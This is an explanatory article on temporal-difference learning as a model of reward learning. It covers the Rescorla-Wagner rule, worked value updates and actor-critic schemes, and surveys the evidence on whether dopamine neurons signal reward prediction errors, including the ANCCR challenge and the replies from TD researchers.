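# Temporal-difference learning as an account of human motivation, and its limits for long-term planning

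## What is temporal-difference learning?

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a method for learning to predict how much reward will follow. The learner keeps a prediction for every situation it meets. When the situation changes, it compares its earlier prediction with the reward it has just received plus its new prediction, and moves the earlier one part of the way toward that total, so it can learn without waiting for the final outcome. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the method in the late 1970s and the 1980s, drawing on psychologists' work with animals. It became a standard tool of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn by trial and error from reward. Neuroscientists took it up in the 1990s because recordings from cells that release the chemical dopamine looked much like the error signal used in TD learning.

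### Conditioning and the Rescorla-Wagner rule

Ivan Pavlov, a Russian physiologist, found that a dog that repeatedly hears a metronome before getting food will come to salivate at the metronome alone. Psychologists call this classical conditioning. The dog has no control over the food, so it can learn only what the sound predicts. An effect called blocking suggests that this learning requires more than two events repeatedly occurring close together. Suppose an animal has learned that a tone comes before food, and the experimenter then starts turning on a light along with the tone. When later tested with the light alone, the animal hardly responds, even though the light and food have occurred together many times. The tone already predicted the food, so the food was no surprise when the light was added.

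In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned surprise into arithmetic. Give every cue a number V for how strongly it predicts the outcome, and let r stand for the size of the outcome that arrives. After each trial, every cue that was present changes as follows:

V(cue) ← V(cue) + α × [r − (sum of V over all cues present)]

The arrow means "becomes". The term in brackets is the surprise, which is the actual outcome minus what the cues together predicted. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the surprise goes into the correction. *Reinforcement learning in the brain* (Niv, 2009) points out that the rule assumes animals learn only when events violate their predictions, and that the predictions from several cues add up.

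The rule predicts blocking. If the tone has reached 1 and the food is worth 1, the bracketed term is zero when the light is added, so the light stays at 0. The rule also predicts that cues can lose strength even when every trial brings food. If a tone and a light are trained separately until each is worth 1, then presented together with the usual single portion of food, the animal expects 2 but gets 1, and both cues weaken. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* compares this to a barista who usually gets a dollar from each of two regular customers. When they walk in together, she expects two dollars but receives one, and she expects less from both afterwards. Animals show this effect. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) traced the rule's influence on research into category learning, social psychology and even colour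 aftereffects, and concluded that few models in experimental psychology had been as influential.

However, the rule treats a whole trial as one moment. It makes the same calculation whether the tone comes two seconds before the food, with it, or after it, even though this timing strongly affects whether an animal learns. The rule also cannot represent when in the trial a prediction occurs, such as at the tone or during the wait.

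Niv also points out that the Rescorla-Wagner rule can't explain second-order conditioning. In one of Pavlov's experiments, a dog that already salivated to a metronome saw a black square just before the metronome sounded, and no food came. After ten such pairings, the dog salivated at the square, even though food had never followed it. Under the rule, the square's value should have stayed at zero or become negative, because the reward r was zero on every trial with the square. This failure is serious because much of what people work for, such as money in Niv's example, is worth having only because of what it predicts.

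### Value and the reward prediction error

Sutton and Barto's remedy was to have the learner predict all the reward still to come instead of the outcome of the current trial.

Reward, in this theory, is the signal a learner receives that counts an outcome as good or bad. A programmer writes it into an artificial agent. A brain has to produce its own, so a drop of juice is a reward only because the brain of a thirsty animal registers it as one. Value is the learned prediction of the reward that will follow from a situation, an action or a thought, and the value function is the whole mapping that assigns a value to each of them. The correct value, at which learning aims, is an average over everything that might happen next:

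V(now) = average of [r(now) + γ × r(one step on) + γ² × r(two steps on) + …]

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a unit of juice counts for 1 if it comes now, 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. With γ at 1, delay does not reduce a reward's value. According to Niv, theorists introduced the factor to keep the endless sum of future rewards finite, but it also fits the fact that people and animals prefer to get rewards sooner. She interprets it as either a constant interest rate or a constant probability, at each step, that the process will end.

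An infinite sum looks like a hopeless thing to learn from experience. What makes it tractable is that the sum contains a copy of itself. Take away the first term, and what remains is the same sum started one step later and discounted once, which is γ times the value of the next situation. Correct values must therefore agree with their neighbours: on average, the value of the present situation equals the reward received now plus the discounted value of the next one. Any mismatch is the reward prediction error, written δ (delta):

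δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received on this step, V(next) is the value of the situation the learner has just entered, and V(now) is the value of the one it is leaving. The error is positive when things have gone better than predicted and negative when they have gone worse. The learner then corrects the earlier prediction by a fraction α of the error:

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

These two lines are the simplest form of TD learning. The name comes from the difference between predictions made at successive times. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* shows that if γ is 0, meaning future reward is ignored, V(next) drops out and the update becomes the Rescorla-Wagner rule again.

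Niv explains that the learner does not need to know the odds that one situation leads to another. If it knew them, it could calculate the average mismatch directly, but an animal in an experiment or a person watching a share price does not. Instead, the learner uses each actual step as one sample, and if it makes its corrections gradually smaller, it reaches the right average over many visits.

### Three trials by hand

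Suppose a monkey sees a light (the cue), waits through a delay, and gets juice worth 1 when the delay ends. No further reward follows the juice. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let every value start at 0.

On the first trial, the monkey passes from cue to delay. No reward comes and the delay's value is still 0, so the error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 and the cue's value stays at 0. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and adding half of it raises the delay's value to 0.5.

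On the second trial, moving from the cue to the delay produces an error of 0.5, even though no juice arrives, because the cue has a value of 0 and the delay has a value of 0.5. The cue's value rises by half the error, to 0.25. The juice is now only 0.5 more than the value predicted during the delay, so the delay's value rises to 0.75. On the third trial, the cue's value rises by half of 0.75 − 0.25, to 0.5, and the delay's value rises by half of 1 − 0.75, to 0.875.

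The cue's appearance also produces an error. The cue arrives without warning, and in this example the uneventful period before it can be given a value of 0, so the error equals the cue's current value.

| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error from cue to delay | Error at the juice | Cue's value afterwards | Delay's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
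| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Training moves the error from the juice to the cue without reducing the total. In every row, the three errors add up to 1 because the predictions in between cancel, leaving the value of the juice, 1, minus the prediction at the start of the trial, 0. The error ends up at the first moment that brings new information, so if an earlier signal always announced the cue, the error would move to that signal.

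If the experimenter withholds the juice from the fully trained monkey, the error at the moment it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, even though nothing happened at that moment. After only three training trials, the error would be −0.875, enough to halve the delay's value. Niv shows the same sequence in a simulation with a tone, a two-second wait and juice, also with no discounting. Starkweather and Uchida (2021), in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, describe how the errors move back through the interval, trial by trial, until the prediction spans it. This gradual movement depends partly on how the simulation represents time. Niv notes that other representations give a different path backward but the same end state.

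Temporal-difference learning can explain Pavlov's black square. Suppose the metronome has a value of 1, and the square is shown before it without any food. On the first pairing, the square gains half of the metronome's value, rising to 0.5. But because no food follows the metronome, its value also drops to 0.5. The square therefore gains nothing on the second pairing and starts to lose value on the third. A cue that gets its value from another cue keeps it only while a reward still follows later in the sequence. Animals behave in much the same way. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* cites an experiment in which further pairings reversed the second-order response, and the new cue came to signal that no food was coming.

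The rule also predicted an effect that nobody had looked for. In an ordinary blocking experiment, the new cue starts at the same time as the old, well-trained one. If the new cue starts earlier, TD learning predicts that it will escape blocking and that the old cue will lose strength to it. E. James Kehoe and two colleagues found both results in 1987 when they tested the blink-like reflex of rabbits.

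It does not explain everything about conditioning, though. An animal that has heard a tone many times with no consequence is later slow to learn that the tone predicts food. Neither rule accounts for this, because the early trials involved no reward and no prediction, and so produced no error to learn from. Animals can also revise their response to a cue that is absent. After training with a tone and light together, further training with the tone alone weakens the response to the light, but both rules update predictions only for cues that are present. The textbook handles such cases with a richer theory, in which the learner tracks how uncertain it is about each cue.

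### Learning a guess from a guess

Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects a prediction using a later prediction, without waiting for the final outcome. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988), which gave the method its first formal theory, illustrates this with a forecaster who estimates every day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday he puts the chance at 50 per cent, and on Tuesday at 75 per cent. The conventional method stores both forecasts until Saturday and then compares them with the weather. A TD learner raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available, so it has less to remember and spreads its computation over the week.

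TD learning has a more important advantage than convenience. Sutton also argued that a later prediction can be better to learn from than the actual outcome. Suppose a player knows from long experience that a certain board position loses nine times in ten. One day the player reaches a new position, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. A learner that waits for the result will associate the new position with a win and rate it highly. A TD learner will associate it with the bad position and rate it poorly. The TD learner's conclusion is sounder because the later win was luck, and the bad position's rating is based on many games rather than one.

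Sutton notes that the argument holds only if each situation, as the learner represents it, contains everything that matters for what comes next. Suppose the bad position usually loses, but always wins when the player reaches it through the new one. TD learning would then wrongly rate the new position as bad, because the bad position's value is an average over histories that should be kept separate. Board games mostly meet the condition, but it is much less clear how far a person's life does.

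Sutton tested the claim of efficiency on a simple problem, a walk along a row of five positions that moves left or right at random until it leaves the row at one end. The task was to estimate, for each position, the chance of finishing on the right. He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and compared seven versions of the learning procedure, from one that in effect learned only from final outcomes to the pure one-step rule given above. When each version was trained repeatedly on the same ten walks until its estimates settled, the one-step rule came closest to the true chances and the outcome-only version did worst. Sutton's explanation is that the outcome-only version, which fits the observed outcomes as closely as possible, also fits chance patterns in those ten walks, whereas the one-step rule arrives at the estimates that would be right if the steps seen in the sample were typical.

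When each learner saw the walks only once, an intermediate version did best. It used an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent situations that lets one error correct the predictions for several of them. The one-step rule carries information back only one step per repetition, so it learns slowly when the outcome is many steps away.

Sutton also proved that the one-step rule converges, on average, to the correct predictions if the learning rate is small enough, each next situation depends only on the present one, and the learner's description of one situation is never a weighted combination of its descriptions of others. The proof covers only prediction, by a learner that observes but does not act.

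### Actor and critic

Unlike Sutton's forecaster, an animal that acts has to work out which earlier events or actions were responsible for a later outcome. This is called the credit assignment problem. For example, a rat that reaches a dead end in a maze has made many turns, and only one of them may have been the mistake.

In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson built a learning system with two parts, now called the actor and the critic. The critic is the value function, and it uses the TD rule to learn how good each situation is. The actor has a tendency to take each available action in each situation, and it adjusts these tendencies using the critic's error, δ. If an action produces a positive δ, the tendency to take it in that situation goes up, and if δ is negative, the tendency goes down. Niv stresses that the actor gets no direct information about outcomes and learns from the error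 instead.

Suppose the rat is at a junction in a maze where food lies several turns away. The critic values the junction at 0.5, the left-hand corridor at 0.8 and the right-hand one at 0.2. With γ at 1, a left turn produces an error of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and a right turn produces −0.3. Although neither turn has brought any food, the rat can learn from each one immediately, so it doesn't have to reconstruct its route when it arrives. This depends on the critic's values being roughly accurate, and the critic has to learn them from journeys that did end in food.

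Instead of using a separate actor, a learner can also store a value for each action in each situation and take the action with the highest value. Niv reports that recordings from dopamine cells in monkeys and rats gave some support to this alternative, but she leaves open which scheme the brain uses. She also notes that actor-critic systems, in general, are not guaranteed to find the best way to behave.

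### Stored values and plans

Both schemes are forms of model-free learning, in which the learner stores values or habits directly from experience and does not predict what an action will lead to. The rat turns left at the junction because it has learned a high value for turning left, or a strong tendency to do so. Neither the value nor the tendency encodes that there is cheese at the end of the corridor, or which way the corridor bends.

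Model-based planning means choosing actions by predicting and evaluating their consequences. It needs a world model, which is the learned knowledge an agent uses to predict what will happen. A planning rat would imagine both routes through the maze, left then right to the cheese and right then left to the bran, and pick the one with the better outcome.

A planner and a purely model-free learner behave differently when something changes. Suppose the rat learns, away from the maze, that the cheese now makes it sick. A planner can use that information the next time it stands at the junction, because its choice depends on a prediction of cheese. A purely model-free rat still has the old value for "left" and will keep turning left until it has made the trip, encountered the cheese, and the prediction error has propagated back to the junction. The model-free rat can choose faster, however, because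 looking up a value takes far less computation than searching through possible futures. Planning also requires values. A planner needs them to rank the imagined cheese above the imagined bran and, when it cannot follow every path to its end, to estimate what lies beyond the point where it stopped.

### Two claims about brains and motives

Two separate claims rest on this mathematics. The first is that it describes how the brain learns. Niv, and later Starkweather and Uchida, hold that brief bursts and pauses in the firing of dopamine cells carry the reward prediction error δ, and that other parts of the brain use it to correct their predictions. Experimenters can test this physiological claim by recording from the cells or by switching them on and off.

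The second claim is that the rule explains what people pursue, because they go after the things that this kind of learning has given a high value. This claim could be false even if the first is true. Predicting a reward is different from wanting it, so the claim needs an account of how prediction leads to desire. It also needs to explain long-range goals, which laboratory animals never face. A long-range goal is an outcome that someone wants now but can reach only after months or years of steps that bring little reward of their own. In the worked example, the cue became valuable because juice had followed it on many trials, but a first-year medical student who wants to be a surgeon has never completed the steps that lead to becoming one.

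## Do dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors?

The dopamine neurons lie mainly in two small regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres reach the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select and motivate actions. By the mid-1990s researchers had good reasons to connect these cells with reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effect on the cells that receive it. Rats will press a bar to stimulate dopamine pathways electrically, often in preference to food or sex, and animals learn more slowly to press a bar for food when given drugs that block dopamine receptors. But these facts fit equally well whether the neurons signal pleasure or prediction error. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers had to record from single neurons while an animal learned.

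### Recordings from monkeys

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) combined such recordings with the mathematics of TD learning. In one task, an untrained monkey received a drop of juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired their burst at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice would have come. No signal marked that moment, which was more than a second after the light, so the monkey's brain must have been keeping time.

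This firing pattern matches the prediction errors in the worked example of the light and the juice. If the neurons signaled pleasure, their response to the juice should not disappear while the monkey is still drinking it.

The 1997 article synthesizes several experiments, so it has no single sample. Schultz and colleagues report that 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons showed these responses, and that different neurons responded similarly. The neurons fired in the same way when a monkey touched a piece of apple as they did for juice. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not cause the same burst. New and startling stimuli did, though usually only for the first few presentations, and a reward prediction error does not obviously explain this response.

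To compare theory with data, the three researchers simulated a TD learner that received a reward 20 time steps after a cue. They represented the cue as a series of signals, one for each step since it appeared, and gave each signal its own adjustable prediction. Over training, the simulated error changed in the same way as the neurons' firing. The researchers conceded that almost nothing was known about how a brain represents a stimulus over time, and much of the later dispute is about the representation they assumed.

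Other monkey experiments soon supported the match between dopamine firing and the TD error. The review *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* lists about two dozen studies that report prediction-error responses. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* cites monkey recordings in which the firing agreed with the TD error in both size and direction.

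### Imitating the error with light

Dopamine activity could resemble a prediction error without the brain learning from it. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested whether it causes learning. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that an experimenter can switch them on through an optical fibre. Their experiment relied on blocking, in which an animal fails to learn about a cue added to one that already predicts the reward. If the animal fails to learn because the expected reward produces no dopamine burst, then triggering a burst artificially should let it learn about the added cue.

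Rats first learned that a sound meant sucrose was available at a port. The experimenters then added a visual cue to the sound but kept the sucrose the same. In one group, a second of light pulses activated the rats' dopamine neurons each time the sucrose arrived. A control group received the same stimulation between trials, and another received the light with the sucrose but lacked the gene that would make their neurons respond to it. The published statistics imply a total of 28 rats. When the visual cue was later presented alone, the first group responded to it more than either control group on the first test trial. Averaged over three test trials, the difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055).

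The stimulation does not seem to have worked by making the sucrose more enjoyable. When Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats while they drank one of two equally liked, differently flavoured solutions, the rats' preference did not change. They also tested the opposite case, a reward worse than expected, by replacing the sucrose with plain water. This should cause a dip in dopamine and teach the rats to stop coming to the port. Control rats soon lost interest, but rats that received stimulation with the water kept responding. The next day, without stimulation, they still went to the port faster than the controls, although they no longer spent more time there.

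The effect also appears in monkeys. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which one picture came before juice alone and another came before juice plus light stimulation of dopamine neurons. The neurons began to respond more strongly to the picture that came before stimulation, and the monkeys came to prefer it.

Switching the cells off has the reverse effect. In an experiment by Chang and colleagues that Starkweather and Uchida review, rats learned that each of two cues meant three food pellets, then got six pellets when the cues came together. Because six was what the cues jointly predicted, neither cue should have lost strength. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine during the last three pellets, the rats later responded less to one of the cues, as if the meal had been disappointing. (The other cue had kept appearing alone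 with its three pellets as a reminder.)

Maes and colleagues tested whether the dopamine burst at a learned cue represents a prediction error or the value itself. They presented a well-trained cue, then a new one, then the usual reward, and suppressed dopamine at the start of the trained cue. If the burst were the value, suppressing it should have erased the expectation of reward and allowed the rats to learn about the new cue. The trained cue still blocked learning about the new one, which favours the prediction-error account. Starkweather and Uchida point out that the suppression was brief, so a value signal could have recovered before the new cue came on.

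### Evidence from people

Researchers can rarely place an electrode beside a dopamine cell in a human brain, so most human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for nearby neural activity. In a typical study, a volunteer learns which pictures lead to juice or money. The researchers then run a TD model through the same trials and search for brain regions whose signal follows the model's prediction errors. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (Kahnt and Schoenbaum, 2025) cites several such studies. O'Doherty and colleagues applied TD models to human reward learning in 2003. Pessiglione and colleagues concluded in 2006 that dopamine-dependent prediction errors underlie people's pursuit of reward, and D'Ardenne and colleagues reported signals from the human ventral tegmental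 area in 2008.

Imaging cannot establish that these signals are dopamine. The scanner measures blood flow, and a change in the striatum could come from cortical input as easily as from the midbrain. A dopamine burst lasts one or two tenths of a second, but the blood response to a single event takes several seconds to rise and fall, so the responses to a cue and to a reward soon after it overlap. Each point in the image also averages over many neurons, which hides any differences among them. Human imaging supports the view that people compute something like a reward prediction error, but for these reasons it adds little to the animal work on which cells compute it.

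### What does the burst teach?

A rat in a blocking experiment may go to the food port when it sees a cue because the cue has gained value, or because the cue reminds it of sucrose, which it wants. The simplest TD learner can learn only the cue's value, whereas a world model would store the link between the cue and the sucrose.

A procedure called sensory preconditioning separates these possibilities. An animal first experiences a tone followed by a light, with no reward, and then learns that the light means food. When the tone is later played alone, the animal looks for food, even though the tone has never come before food. The light had no value during the first stage, so every prediction error was zero, and a TD learner that stores only values would have learned nothing about the tone. (In Pavlov's experiment with the black square, by contrast, the metronome already had value when the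 square began to precede it.) The animal must have stored the fact that the tone leads to the light.

Dopamine seems to take part in this learning. Kahnt and Schoenbaum cite a 2017 study in which Sharpe and colleagues concluded that dopamine bursts are sufficient and necessary for learning such links. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three further experiments, in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons with light while the rats learned relationships between events, some with reward and some without. In all three, the cues that came before the stimulation did not gain value. They became linked to whatever followed, whether a reward or another neutral cue.

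Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, reached a similar view by presenting rats with a cue just after a reward. Such a cue acquires two kinds of association with that particular reward, one that promotes responding and one that suppresses it. Silencing dopamine neurons during the transition from reward to cue abolished both. If the dopamine signal only added or subtracted value, the cue should have come to either promote responding or suppress it, not both.

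Another way to hold value constant is identity unblocking, which changes only the type of reward. Suppose a rat expects chocolate milk after a tone but gets vanilla milk, which it likes just as much. The value error is zero, so the rat should not learn about a light introduced with the switch. If it does learn, it must be responding to the change of flavour. Takahashi and colleagues reported in 2017 that dopamine neurons respond to unexpected changes of this kind. Howard and Kahnt reported in 2018 that the human midbrain does too, using scans in which the signal correlated with changes in people's expectations about which reward was coming. Kahnt and Schoenbaum draw on both studies, among others, to conclude that dopamine carries richer information than value alone.

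One proposal, the generalized prediction error, is that the brain applies the TD subtraction to every feature it predicts. The switch from chocolate to vanilla then produces an error of −1 for chocolate and +1 for vanilla. These errors cancel in value but still record the change in flavor. (When such predictions extend over future steps, they form the successor representation.) A single number broadcast to the whole brain could not carry both errors, but a pattern across many neurons could. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) report in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* that groups of dopamine neurons do carry information about which feature was mispredicted.

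This evidence does not rule out a role for value, though. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* notes that animals will press levers, poke their noses into holes and return to places just to receive dopamine stimulation. An account in which dopamine only links events to one another has to explain why its release also strengthens actions.

In a separate revision, Dabney and colleagues proposed in 2020 that dopamine neurons use a distributional code, in which the neurons still signal errors in predicted value but do not all predict the same average. Suppose a cue leads to either 0 or 10 drops of juice with equal probability. A standard learner settles on a prediction of 5. A learner that gives positive errors three times the weight of negative ones settles at 7.5, where the weighted errors balance, and one with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. A population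 with many such biases preserves the spread of possible rewards as well as their average. If this is right, recordings that show one neuron responding to a given reward with a burst and another with a dip would not be evidence against the prediction-error account, because the two neurons would have different predictions.

### Learning backwards from rewards

The most direct challenge to TD is the claim that dopamine neurons don't signal reward prediction errors at all. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposed an alternative model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations, pronounced "anchor"). Its premise is that predicting the future takes a lot of work because most sights and sounds lead to nothing. Rewards are rare and easy to recognize, so it would take less work for an animal to wait for a reward and then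 search its memory for the cause.

In ANCCR, learning starts when something important happens, such as a drop of sucrose. The animal checks whether a given cue came shortly before, and compares this with how often it would find the cue in recent memory at any ordinary moment. A cue that precedes sucrose more often than chance would allow is a candidate cause. The animal then turns this backward association into a forward prediction with Bayes' rule:

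P(reward follows cue) = P(cue came before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a mouse hears a tone 100 times and gets ten drops of sucrose, each after a tone. The backward association is perfect, because a tone preceded every drop. Multiplying it by the ratio of drops to tones gives the forward prediction, 1 × 10/100, or 10 per cent. Once the association between tone and sucrose passes a threshold, the mouse treats the tone as a cause of sucrose. The tone then becomes an event whose own causes the mouse should learn, and in this model dopamine marks such events.

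ANCCR reproduces many of the classic findings, including blocking and the effects of reward size and probability, so those findings can't be used to choose between the theories. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests for which they expected the theories to make different predictions. They used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, in mice.

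In the simplest experiment, mice that had never taken part in an experiment before received drops of sucrose at random times, on average every 12 seconds. TD predicts that the first drops will produce the largest dopamine response, and that the response will shrink a little as the mouse learns to expect sucrose there. ANCCR predicts that the response will grow, because a mouse with no history of sucrose has little basis yet for treating it as important. The response grew in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so it is hard to argue that the response grew because they were slowly discovering that sucrose is good. The response to a drop was also larger after a longer wait, whereas TD predicts a larger error when a reward comes sooner than expected. This pattern held over more than 800 drops.

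Several other tests also went ANCCR's way.

| What the experimenters did | TD prediction, in the versions tested | ANCCR prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught mice that a tone precedes sucrose | Dopamine response to the tone grows in step with licking | Dopamine response comes first, licking later and more suddenly | Dopamine response appeared long before licking |
| Lengthened the wait for sucrose from 3 to 9 seconds for good | Response to the tone shrinks | Little or no change | No significant change |
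| Stopped giving sucrose after the tone | Response to the tone falls to zero as licking stops | Response outlasts the licking | Response outlasted the licking |
| Let a second cue arrive during the wait for the first cue's sucrose | Dopamine dips | A smaller but positive response | A smaller but positive response |

### Replies from the TD side

The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay by a researcher whose group works on TD and dopamine, objects that TD is a broad class of models and that Jeong and colleagues tested only simple ones. It also questions the contrast between TD as forward-looking and ANCCR as backward-looking, since a TD learner uses an error at the time of reward to revise its estimates of earlier situations. On this view, ANCCR differs from TD because it learns how often cues precede rewards rather than how much reward to expect.

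The essay then gives two results that ANCCR handles badly. In a 2020 experiment, the author's group trained mice to run toward a reward in virtual reality and sometimes teleported them nearer to it or farther away. Dopamine briefly jumped or dropped at each teleport, as expected if it tracks moment-to-moment changes in value. Jeong and colleagues had claimed that their model reproduced these data, but the essay's author examined the output of their code and disagreed. The second result is that dopamine dips further when an omitted reward was likely than when it was unlikely. TD predicts this directly, without the extra assumptions that ANCCR needs.

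In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained 30 mice with two odours. Water followed odour A 75 per cent of the time and never followed the other odour. On some trials there was neither odour nor water. After five sessions, some mice began to receive extra water without warning on most of these blank trials. Others received the same extra water, but a new odour, C, came before it.

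The chance of water after odour A remained 75 per cent in all groups. In both groups given extra water, the chance of water on trials without odour A rose from 0 to 50 per cent, and half of all rewards now came without odour A before them. A theory based only on how often odour A and water occur together should therefore predict the same result for both groups, whether it works forwards from the odour or backwards from the water. Yet mice that got unannounced water licked much less in response to odour A, while mice that got announced water hardly changed. Recordings from 13 of the mice showed the same pattern in the dopamine response to odour A, which fell greatly with unannounced water and less with announced water.

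TD can explain the difference because the error at odour A is the value after the odour minus the value just before it. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable, so value rises less when the odour arrives. When odour C announces the extra water, much of the value can attach to C instead. But this explanation works only if the learner represents the time between trials in the right way. Qian and colleagues found that a TD model with no representation of that time predicted no change in either group, while one with perfect timing of the whole interval predicted a fall in both. Neural networks trained with TD errors developed internal states much like those of their best hand-built model, which suggests the representation is a natural one. Still, the explanation depends mostly on the representation, and a theory is harder to refute if researchers can choose its representation after seeing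 the data.

Independent evidence indicates that dopamine responses depend on more than the cue in front of the animal. Starkweather and Uchida describe a task in which a monkey had to look at one of two targets, and the rewarded target switched sides without notice. After a single unrewarded look at the old side, the monkey's dopamine neurons responded strongly to the other target, although looking at that target had not yet been rewarded since the switch. A TD learner can reproduce this response if it calculates value from a belief state, which is a set of probabilities over the situations it might be in. Computing the belief state requires a model of the task, so a TD learner that uses one is not purely model-free.

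The laboratory behind ANCCR has answered that cues may generalize to one another. If a mouse partly treats odour C as odour A, then water after C counts to some degree as water after A, and the backward association survives. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, report signs of such generalization in their own mice. But the main experiment in the same study requires rewards after one cue to weaken the memory of another. To fit both results, mice would have to generalize enough between the two odours to preserve the association, but too little between the two tones to do the same.

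That main experiment tests forgetting. Animals that stop responding to an unrewarded cue usually start again quickly when the reward returns, so the memory must have survived. TD models often explain this by assuming that the animal infers a hidden change of context and stores a separate set of values for each context. In ANCCR's simpler explanation, the animal updates the backward association only when a reward arrives, so presenting the cue without reward leaves the association unchanged. Only rewards that come without the cue should erase it.

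Jeong and colleagues taught mice that either of two tones led to sucrose half the time. One group then heard only the first tone, without sucrose, until they stopped licking in response. For another group, the experimenters mixed these unrewarded trials with rewarded trials of the second tone. When both tones later led to sucrose again, the first group relearned the first tone within a few trials. The other group took as long as they had originally, and 40 per cent of them never relearned it. Suppressing dopamine when sucrose arrived after the second tone prevented this erasure of the first tone's memory. In a further group, the rewarded trials of the second tone began only after the mice had stopped responding to the first, more than two days later in some comparisons, yet these trials still erased the memory. The hidden-context models do not predict this, because by then the animal should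 have stored the old memory under another context, where it would be protected.

### The time between rewards

The same laboratory has found a regularity that no standard TD model predicts. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to associate a quarter-second tone with sucrose. The gap between one reward and the next tone was about one minute for 19 mice and ten minutes for another 19. Both groups trained for about an hour a day, so the first got 50 pairings a day and the second got six. The mice with one-minute gaps learned in about 94 pairings, and those with ten-minute gaps learned in about nine. Both groups therefore took about the same total time to learn, and nine out of ten pairings in the one-minute group made no difference.

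| Gap between trials | Pairings before mice licked at the tone | Gaps added together (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

Dopamine followed the same rule. A response to the tone emerged after about 36 pairings with one-minute gaps and 3.6 with ten-minute gaps, in both cases well before the mice began to lick. Mice that learned to fear a tone before a shock showed the same scaling. The rule broke down at the longest gap, where it predicted learning in 1.3 pairings and the mice needed 3.6, so the result can't be safely extended to rewards that are months apart.

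Burke and colleagues ruled out several ordinary explanations for why mice learned in fewer pairings when the gaps between them were long. Mice with one-minute gaps learned no faster per pairing when they had only six pairings a day instead of 50, so the advantage of long gaps did not come from being fresh or thirsty. Leaving such mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes without rewards did not help them much. Mice with long gaps still learned quickly when unrewarded tones were added to the gaps. They also did so when chocolate milk was added, although they took slightly more pairings, 12 on average. The speed of learning per pairing depends mainly on the interval between rewards of the same kind.

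ANCCR implies that when rewards are ten times rarer, each one must change the animal's backward association ten times as much. The animal updates this association only at rewards, but it tracks the overall frequency of cues and rewards continuously. Bayes' rule is valid here only if both estimates cover the same period, so the update at each reward has to be larger when rewards are further apart.

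The modeller chooses the learning rate α in a TD model, and the mathematics doesn't tie it to the spacing of rewards. The model still produces some spacing effect if the time between trials has its own value, because longer gaps lower that value and so increase the error at the cue. Burke and colleagues fitted a model of this type and found the effect far too weak. When they made the learning rate increase with the interval between rewards, TD fit the behaviour much better, scoring 352.7 compared with 445.5 for the unmodified model and 347.2 for ANCCR (lower is better). The altered model still needed more total training time at longer gaps, and it didn't reproduce the final size of the dopamine response. TD can therefore roughly account for the finding by using ANCCR's learning-rate rule, but it doesn't explain why the learning rate should follow that rule.

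### What is secure and what is disputed

Dopamine neurons fire in a burst at an unexpected reward and at the cue that comes to predict it, and their activity dips when a predicted reward fails to arrive. These findings are well established, and advocates of ANCCR accept them but try to derive them in another way. Experiments have also established that brief dopamine activity at the time of an outcome changes what an animal learns about the events before it. Adding this activity strengthened learning, and removing it weakened learning.

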